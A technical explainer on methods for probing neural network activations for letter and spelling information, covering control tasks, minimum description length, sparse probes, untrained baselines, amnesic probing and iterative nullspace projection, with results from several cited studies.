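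Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an unregularized logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, raised the correlation to 0.65, and an L2 penalty raised it to 0.76. All three probes gave large weights to a corner of the channel grid that contained only a distracting signal. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. Brain researchers still use the conversion, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

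For letters, though, each channel's covariance with the label is easier to get and gives nearly the same information. In the simulation, these covariances recovered the pattern about as well as the converted weights did. Haufe and colleagues prove that the covariances and the converted weights are equivalent for ordinary least-squares regression, and approximately so for other probes. With a yes-or-no label, the covariance is proportional to the difference between a unit's average activation for K words and for other words. An experimenter who wants to know which units respond to K can therefore score them one at a time and ignore the probe's weights.

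Neither method corrects for a biased word list. Suppose a quarter of the words contain K but not M, a quarter contain M but not K, and the rest contain neither. The response of unit 2 is then −1/3, because no word with a K also has an M. This value accurately describes the recordings, but the correlation comes from the choice of words, not from the network.

### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe cannot learn some properties. Suppose that unit 1 equals $k$, unit 2 equals $m$, and the property is "contains exactly one of K and M". Words with the property have activations (1, 0) or (0, 1), and words without it have (0, 0) or (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe, typically a small network with its own hidden layer, can learn the rule easily.

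The objection is that the two units encode K and M separately, and only the probe combines them. Gurnee and colleagues note that a powerful enough probe, such as GPT-3 trained on token embeddings, could surely find any property, even one the original model didn't represent. They favor directions because a network's main operations are weighted sums. The next layer can directly read a property that lies along a direction, but would need extra computation to decode a more complicated encoding.

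Linear probes have a milder form of the same problem. A probe that adds the activations of these two units and sets the threshold at 1.5 detects words that contain both K and M, although the network never computed that property either.

Belinkov describes the opposing view, from Pimentel and colleagues, that an experimenter should use the most complex probe because probing estimates how much information the activations carry about a property, and a weak probe may underestimate it. They are right if the goal is to measure total information. But in an image network, a perfect probe would do at least as well on the pixels as on any hidden layer, so its accuracy would not show whether the layers had made the letter easier to read.

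A better reason to try a nonlinear probe is that the experimenter may have chosen the wrong label. Gurnee and colleagues describe a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could decode the color of each piece only with nonlinear probes, yet editing the encoding they found changed the network's predictions as expected. Later work found that the network linearly encoded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A piece's color depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, just as "exactly one of K and M" depends on both letters, so decoding color required a nonlinear probe.

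Voita and Titov proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This length reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as how many errors it makes, so it is short for a property that a simple probe can learn from a few examples. Pimentel and colleagues suggested reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities.

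A linear probe is the sensible default for letters. Barez and colleagues advise caution in interpreting a nonlinear probe that does much better, but running both can still help to explain a rise in probe accuracy across layers. Acharya and colleagues fitted only linear probes, and they note that a small nonlinear one might have read more from the word's own tokens. If so, later layers may partly have made existing information easier to read instead of adding to it.

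### Limiting the number of units

A sparse probe, usually called a "k-sparse probe", is limited to a small number of units, k. When k is 1, it is a single-unit test with a fitted threshold. Raising k shows how many units are needed to identify the letter well.

Choosing the units is difficult because there are so many combinations. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia language models, and a layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 MLP units, which can form about 92 billion sets of three. They compared several shortcuts with a method that searches for the best set, then retrained a logistic regression on the units from each method. The scores below are average F1 on held-out data for over 100 features, such as parts of speech and programming languages.

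| How the units were chosen | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference between class means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in an L1-regularized probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search for the best set | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The simplest method was nearly as good as the search and took 0.3 seconds instead of 53. Random units also did quite well. For comparison, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of only 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive. All the scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer scored highest on the held-out data.

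The comparison may also be unfair to the more careful methods. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 units with the largest difference between class means, and only 50 for the search. Unit 2 from the example has a difference of zero for K, so in a large layer it would be discarded before the search began, and the pair that identifies K perfectly would never be found. A sparse probe can also omit units that respond to the letter. If two units carry the same signal, the probe needs only one, so finding both requires removing the first and searching again.

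Gurnee and colleagues' closest test to letter identity was for particular prefixes and suffixes; they did not probe for individual letters. Sparse probes detected these prefixes and suffixes poorly, but probes with access to many units were fairly accurate. They suggest that a model doesn't need dedicated units for these features because the token embedding already contains the information. The same could be true of letters, in which case a failed sparse probe would be weak evidence that a language model lacks spelling information.

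When one unit predicts a feature poorly but several together predict it well, there are at least two possible explanations. One is superposition, where each unit responds to many unrelated things and only their combination is specific. Gurnee and colleagues found three units that all responded to "social security" and also to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Another explanation is that each unit detects a different case of the feature. For example, "contains K" might combine a unit for K in first place with others for K in second and third place, like the position-specific units that Agrawal and Dehaene found. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by checking which units are active together. A word with one K would activate all the units in a superposed code, but only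 one of the position-specific units.

The choice of inputs without the feature matters as much for probes as it does for single-unit scores. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish 21 two-word phrases from phrases that shared only one of the words, and found many single units that did so almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same units responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to choose among such mixed units by learning a new set of units without using labels.

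### Selective units and probe accuracy

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a linear probe does best on the most selective units, using four image networks, including AlexNet. For each class of photograph, they sorted the units in a layer into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more active each unit was for that class than for others and how active it was overall. They then trained a separate probe on each group.

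Many of the groups gave high accuracy. The best groups contained the units that most strongly favored either the class or everything else. A probe can give a unit a negative weight, so a unit that reliably switches off for K is as useful as one that reliably switches on.

They then removed each group and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. In AlexNet, removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active overall caused most of the damage. Removing it from one layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, while "junco", a bird, never fell more than 60. The groups that responded more strongly to other classes were among the best for probing, but removing them did little harm.

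This design can't measure how much an unselective unit adds to a selective one, because each probe uses units from only one band of selectivity. For the letter K, units 1 and 2 would probably fall into different bands, so no probe would use both. The probe on unit 1 would confuse "kit" with "mat", and the probe on unit 2 would perform at chance.

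## Checking whether the probe learned the task by itself

A penalty on large weights limits a linear probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels, but doesn't show how much of that ability is left. Hewitt and Liang measure it by training the probe again on random labels. They draw these labels after the network's training has ended, so the network cannot have encoded them.

### How a control task works

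Their first example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. The control task is built in four steps:

1. For each word type, draw one tag at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data. "Ran" might get the tag for adjectives.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations, with the same settings and the same training and test sentences.
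4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags to get the probe selectivity.

The second step makes the control informative. Because each word type has one tag, a probe can beat chance on new sentences, but only by identifying the word from its activations and memorizing its tag. If every occurrence of "ran" had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same procedure.

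How well a perfect memorizer would do depends on the split. If a share $s$ of the test words also occur in training, and chance accuracy on the rest is $c$, the ceiling for the control is

$$s + (1-s)\,c.$$

In running text most test words also occur in training, so the ceiling is close to 100 percent.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. It builds a vector for each word from the word's letters, then passes it through two layers that also use the rest of the sentence. The table gives percentages for the first of these layers. By default, the nonlinear probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Dropout switched off 40 percent of the probe's inputs and hidden units at random during training. The last setting limited the linear probe to 10 directions and the nonlinear probes to 10 units per hidden layer.

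| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
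| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All nine probes have accuracies within half a point of each other on the real tags, but on the random tags their accuracies range from 64 to 94 percent. Accuracy on the real tags therefore gives almost no indication of how much a probe can memorize. High accuracy on the random tags shows only that a probe could have memorized the real tags.

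Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe at the time, made the nonlinear probes slightly less selective. Stopping the training early did little. Shrinking the hidden layers worked much better. Training on 10 percent or 1 percent of the sentences did too, because the probes needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorize random ones. An L2 penalty also helped, but only at certain strengths, which the experimenter has to search for.

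The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control gave each word type one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. The bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one, scored 89.0 and 82.4. These selectivities are probably low partly because three rules are easier to memorize than 45 tags. For the same reason, the selectivity of a yes-or-no probe for K isn't comparable with that of a probe choosing among 26 letters.

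Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probes were more likely to label a singular name ending in S, such as "Operations" in the name of a company, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes had combined separate signals for names and plurals into a category of their own. In the same way, a probe could detect "both K and M" in a network that encodes only the two letters separately.

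Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent, against 96.6 on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut for predicting the tag.

This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the second layer encodes parts of speech better. Accuracy on the real tags was lower there, so selectivity rose only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 to 65.2 percent. Selectivity can rise just because a layer has lost information about which word it is processing. If a letter probe's selectivity rises through the layers of a language model, the experimenter needs both accuracies to tell whether the letter became easier to read or the token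 became harder to recognize.

### Random letters

As a control for a first-letter probe, the experimenter assigns each token type a random letter, in the same proportions as the real first letters. For example, "kit" might get R, "sit" might get K, and "bake" might also get R. The experimenter then trains the same 26-way probe on these letters.

Suppose that 2,000 tokens each appear in ten sentences, and the experimenter splits the sentences randomly into training and test sets. Nearly every test token also occurs in training, so the ceiling is close to 100 percent. If the probe scores 98 percent on the real letters and 90 percent on the random ones, its selectivity is only 8 points. The control works as intended here, because it shows that the probe could have reached most of the 98 percent by memorizing, which makes that score weak evidence that the embeddings encode spelling.

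In a type-disjoint split, $s$ is zero and the ceiling falls to $c$. If the letters are evenly spread, $c$ is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. If 12 percent of the words begin with S and the control keeps that proportion, a probe can reach about 12 percent by always answering S. In both cases, subtracting the control's accuracy gives almost the same number as subtracting the accuracy of the best constant answer, which doesn't require a second probe.

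The control also doesn't rule out shortcuts that survive such a split. In the earlier example, where half the tokens have three letters and half have ten, a rule based only on length detects E with 70 percent accuracy. About 52 percent of the tokens contain an E, so a control with random labels would score about 52 percent. A probe that uses only length would therefore have a selectivity of 18 points. Related tokens cause the same problem. "Dog" and "dogs" share their real first letter, which helps the real probe, but their random letters are assigned independently, so their similarity doesn't help the control probe.

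Running the control is still an easy way to find mistakes in the code. Suppose the experimenter gives "kit" the same random letter with and without a leading space. If a bug puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe's accuracy on the control will rise above chance.

A better control for a type-disjoint split keeps the suspected shortcut and randomizes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with position as the suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could predict success fairly well from position alone.

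One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

For letters, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels among words of the same length, separately in the training and test sets. In the example with E, a control probe could then reach 70 percent by reading length from the activations, and the 18 points of selectivity would disappear. This control is similar to the nuisance floor, but it measures how well the probe can use the network's encoding of length, whereas the floor uses the length itself.

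### Two letter-counting studies without the control

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word from a language model's activations. They argue that control tasks don't apply to this experiment. No word or token in their test sets appears in training, so a probe that had memorized the training words would perform at chance on the test words. They add that each word made of several tokens is a new combination, that token identifiers don't reveal spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorize.

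They are right that memorizing whole words can't help. Their other arguments are weaker. A linear probe scored 71 percent on random tags in the ELMo experiments, so a linear probe can still memorize. Their word-level split also holds out words but not tokens, so a new word can contain tokens the probe saw in training. When a word has several tokens, the probe reads the activations at the last one. If "ness" is a token, every word that ends in it contains at least two Ss, and a probe could apply what it learned from "kindness" to "darkness". Their separate test on individual tokens avoids this problem because it holds out the tokens themselves.

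Datta and colleagues conclude that their results reflect what the representations contain rather than superficial memorization. But a probe can avoid memorization and still use a shortcut. They sampled 1,000 words for each count of a letter, and words with three Es tend to be longer than words with one, so the probe could have used word length to predict the count. A random-label control would not have revealed this, so their reasons for omitting it are mostly sound. They still needed another check instead.

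Acharya and colleagues also omit the random-label control, but they say they don't rely on Datta and colleagues' argument. Instead, they combine held-out words with the nuisance floor. This seems better for letters because the floor can also expose shortcuts such as length.

Datta and colleagues also write that Hewitt and Liang (2019) accept disjoint splits as a valid remedy, but that paper only mentions in passing that earlier researchers had used "careful task design".

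### Six false positives

Even when no test input occurs in training, a control can reveal that the score was badly chosen. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained nonlinear probes to see whether six language models encode the answers to 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. Each probe ranked all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and was counted as right if the correct answer was among its top ten.

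For the typical color of an object, the probes scored between 82 and 88 percent on all six models. The control probes, trained on randomly reassigned colors, scored between 88 and 99 percent. They could not have scored this high by memorizing, because the test objects were new to both sets of probes. But the task has only about eight colors, so a probe could score well by ignoring the object and listing every color. Nadaf required each probe to beat its control by at least 5 points, and all six results failed this test.

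A baseline that always lists the ten most common answers would have revealed the same problem, but the control works even if the experimenter hasn't worked out what chance is. Someone who assumed that chance was ten divided by the vocabulary size would have found 88 percent very impressive.

These scores can't support Nadaf's further conclusion that none of the decoders can recover color information that depends on the object. If a probe can be right about 90 percent of the time without using any information about the object, a top-ten score has almost no room to improve when that information is there. Counting only the first guess would be a fairer test. The test set also had only 17 objects, a fifth of the 85, so a single object changes the score by almost 6 points, which is more than the required margin.

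The same correction matters for letters. Ten guesses among 26 equally common letters would include the right one 38 percent of the time, and the first-letter controls scored between 18 and 40 percent. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe scored 33 percent, which was no evidence of spelling information because its control scored 31 percent. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored 91 percent and its control 35 percent.

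### Selectivity below zero and above one

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to follow 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at all 19 points they measured for two of the properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, while a random control label depends only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. The control labels were therefore easier to predict than the real ones.

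Negative selectivity here doesn't mean that the models lack the information. The control scores changed little during training while the real scores rose, so selectivity rose steadily. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their timing results where selectivity is negative. A clearly negative value would be more suspicious for letters, because a word's spelling, like its random control letter, doesn't depend on the sentence. A probe that can memorize random letters should be able to memorize the real ones just as well, so the experimenter should look for an error.

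The opposite problem occurred with properties that are numbers, such as how probable a word is after the one before it. The score for these is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. Always predicting the average gives zero, and worse predictions give a negative score. Wang and colleagues used type-disjoint splits for these properties, so their control probes had nothing useful to apply to the test words, and their $R^2$ was below zero. Subtracting a negative number raises the result. If the real score is 0.6 and the control −0.5, selectivity is 1.1, although no probe can have an $R^2$ above 1. Some of their selectivities did exceed 1. Anyone who probes for a numerical property such as a letter count should report both scores, or count a negative control as zero.

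Their experiment on subject–verb agreement includes a more informative comparison. The probe predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Always giving the more common answer is right 66.9 percent of the time, and predicting from the last word alone is right 84.7 percent. The second figure is the accuracy a probe would reach on the real labels by memorizing words, which a control with random labels can't measure.

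### The objection to weak probes

Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. A probe can't learn to predict a property from activations that contain no information about it. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the property $T$ and the representation $R$:

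$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on the true distribution can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound.

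The argument is valid, but mutual information is the wrong quantity for letters. Each token has its own vector, so the vector determines the token and therefore its spelling. If the first letters are evenly spread, the embeddings contain $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7, bits about the first letter, which is the maximum. The same is true of a table of random vectors, so mutual information can't distinguish a model that has learned to spell from one that has learned nothing. A type-disjoint split can, because it tests whether a rule learned from some tokens works on others.

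Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sentences. Assuming that no two contexts produce the same vector, they prove that the language model BERT's vectors contain as much information about a property as the original sentence. They concede that probing may therefore not be well founded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Researchers can still ask Hewitt and Liang's question, with "easy to extract" in place of "encoded".

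They also propose an alternative to random labels, called a control function. It keeps the real labels and removes information from the representation, for example by replacing each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. The "gain" is how much information the removal costs:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

By this measure, BERT carried more information about parts of speech than the word-level control in only five of 11 languages. It carried more about grammatical dependencies in all 11, but by at most 12 percent. For letters, a word-level control would be useless, since the word already determines its spelling. A control function that keeps only the word's length would make more sense, because the gain would then measure information about the letter beyond what length provides.

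A probe's loss also depends on both how much information is missing from the activations and how badly the probe fits the information that is there, so two representations can give equal losses for different reasons. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends using a control instead of relying on the loss alone. It also finds that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent. With token embeddings, for example, shuffling the vectors among the tokens has the same effect as shuffling the letters, because both pair vectors with letters at random.

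### Counting the bits needed to learn the task

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a feature. In the letter example, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors of 8,000 tokens, but only the sender knows the tokens' first letters. The sender sends the letters in blocks. There is no trained probe yet for the first block, so each letter in it takes 4.7 bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the letters sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A letter to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make the message short.

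| Block | Bits per letter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| Next 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Next 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Last 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |

With these invented costs, the whole message takes 15,700 bits, compared with 37,600 without a probe. In general, with $C$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 C \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n),$$

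where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov call this the online code. They also test a variational code, which sends the probe's weights along with the labels and so penalizes complicated probes directly. The two methods agreed in their experiments.

They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the two-hidden-layer probe, one of the least selective in the original study. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is the word vector before any context is added.

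| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the code for the real tags is much shorter than for the random ones, even though selectivity is −2.6 points, which would suggest that the vectors are useless for tagging. The code is shorter because a probe can apply what it learns about real tags to new words, whereas it has to learn each random tag separately. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the code lengths differ by a factor of more than five. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs and found that code length, unlike accuracy, was stable across them, so an experimenter doesn't have to search for a selective probe.

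The method works well for letters because, if each token appears once, every new block contains only tokens the probe hasn't seen, which makes the test type-disjoint. But the probe can still use shortcuts. In the vocabulary of three-letter and ten-letter tokens, knowing only a token's length shortens the code for "contains E" from 1.00 to 0.88 bits per token. A short code shows that some regularity is easy to learn, but the experimenter still has to check whether that regularity is the spelling.

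### Untrained networks

Another common check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's context-free word vectors but replaced the layers above them with an untrained network. A linear probe on this network identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent on ELMo's trained second layer. Training those layers seems to have made almost no difference, judging by accuracy alone.

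The control tasks suggest that probes on the two networks may instead reach the same accuracy in different ways, with the probe on the untrained network relying more on word identity. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained second layer, so words were easier to recognize from the untrained network's activations. Zhang and Bowman reported in 2018 that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had less training data, which supports this explanation. The two networks also differed more on the harder task of finding grammatical dependencies, where a bilinear probe scored 84.5 percent on the trained second layer and 79.9 percent on the untrained network.

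The baseline was partly trained, since it started from ELMo's own word vectors. Its 96.3 percent therefore doesn't measure how well a probe could do without any learned information. To measure that, an experimenter would have to randomize the word vectors too.

The score to expect from a letter probe on an untrained network depends on the network's input. With random token embeddings and a type-disjoint split, the probe should be at chance, as Itzhak and Levy found when their spelling probe got no words right from random vectors. Any higher score points to a leak or a shortcut in the data. An image network's input already shows the letter, and random layers can preserve its shape or even make it easier to classify, as they did for Alain and Bengio's digits. A high score on an untrained image network therefore doesn't mean that the probe learned the task by itself. The difference between the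 trained and untrained image networks at each layer measures how much training made the letter easier to read.

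## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A letter probe can pass every control described so far and still read information that the network does not use, because those controls only test where the probe's accuracy comes from. To find out whether the network's output depends on that information, researchers have to change the activations, but this can produce misleading results.

### Information that doesn't affect the answer

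Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. The researchers then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present on other sentences.

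In a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8 percent of the time. Its accuracy was nearly the same, 82.9 percent, when the same kind of network had been trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Chance was 50 percent. The probe could not have memorized the verbs, because those in its test sentences were new to it. Results for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object were similar.

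Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Networks that started with random vectors gave lower scores, around 63 percent for tense, but again the score hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

In the researchers' last experiment, a network had to judge whether two strings of As and Bs began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a C inserted at a random later position. The C was irrelevant to the right answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded the C less clearly. Perhaps a large network keeps the irrelevant letter because training doesn't reward discarding it.

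Even information that the task requires can fail to reach the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign "apple" to one key and, hundreds of tokens later, "banana" to another, then ask for the first key's value. On trials where the model named a wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, where chance was 2 percent.

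### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. They removed directions from the last layer until no linear probe did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the intact model was right 94 percent of the time. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

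| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
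| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did no harm. Coarse part of speech was only slightly more decodable than fine part of speech, but removing the coarse version did far less damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a decodable property may not matter to the output.

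The result for grammatical dependencies is weaker than it looks. BERT's activation vector has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model needs information about these dependencies. But when they hid the word to be predicted, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67 percent, which by their own rule is no evidence that the model uses the information.

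The drop in accuracy also varied by part of speech. When the word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 74 percentage points on conjunctions but only 9 on nouns. In one case, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest removal takes away only the direction that the probe found. If $\hat w$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

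$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

This projection sets the activation along $\hat w$ to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Removing a single unit, as Bowers and colleagues did in the word network, is the special case in which $\hat w$ is that unit's axis.

Researchers commonly interpret a large drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still there. Let $y$ be 1 for words with a K and 0 for others, and suppose that two units both carry it:

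$$h = (y, y).$$

If the probe reads only the first unit, then $\hat w = (1,0)$, and removing this direction gives $h' = (0,y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the K from the second unit without error. The network fails at the task if its later layers read the first unit, but does as well as before if they read the second. K is equally decodable in both cases, so the size of the drop in performance shows only which copy the network was reading.

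If the two copies had the same scale, a probe with an L2 penalty would weight the two units equally, and removing that direction would delete both copies. But if $h = (y, 2y)$ and the experimenter standardizes the units before fitting, the probe's weights on the original activations are in the ratio 2 to 1. Removing that direction leaves $(-0.6y,\ 1.2y)$, from which a new probe can read the K perfectly.

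Standardizing can also make the removal too weak. The conversion divides each weight by the unit's standard deviation, which gives the largest weights to units that barely vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the probe's direction accounted for no more of the variation in the activations than a random direction did. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent, but this result doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

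To detect these failures, Jiang recommends the refit check, which trains a new probe on the activations after the removal. Jiang ran it on small networks with four layers of 128 units, each trained on one of three tasks. In Parity, the network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as they swap and rotate, which gives six possible answers. In Dyck, it outputs how deeply a bracket is nested. Each task had five network designs with four training runs each, for 60 cases in total. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 cases. On Dyck, the removal cut the networks' task accuracy by up to about a third, even though the new probe did as well as the old one.

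### Removing directions until the probe fails

Elazar and colleagues had used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a yes-or-no property such as "contains K", it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for K and scale its weights to length 1, giving $\hat w_1$.
2. Remove this direction from all the activation vectors.
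3. Train a new probe on what is left, giving $\hat w_2$, and remove that too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

Each probe's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so after $n$ rounds the result is

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h\cdot\hat w_i)\,\hat w_i.$$

The name comes from the nullspace of a probe, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.

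INLP prevents only linear probes from reading a feature. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender associations, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0 percent.

Jiang applied INLP to the small networks, with a limit of 100 directions, at the first layer where the answer became readable. The score is the relative drop, the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses:

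$$D = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On Parity and S3, removing one direction produced drops of 0 to 4.9 percent, but removing the whole set gave very different results. In this table, Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer alternatives to the transformer that carry a running state, and LSTM and GRU are older recurrent networks. Chance is 50 percent for Parity and 17 percent for S3.

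| Task and network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Relative drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 19% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
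| S3, Mamba | 97 | 22% | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 56% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 35% | 0.85 | 0.03 |

In nine of the ten rows, the drop is between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random directions. Jiang concludes that the networks depend heavily on representations that had looked irrelevant.

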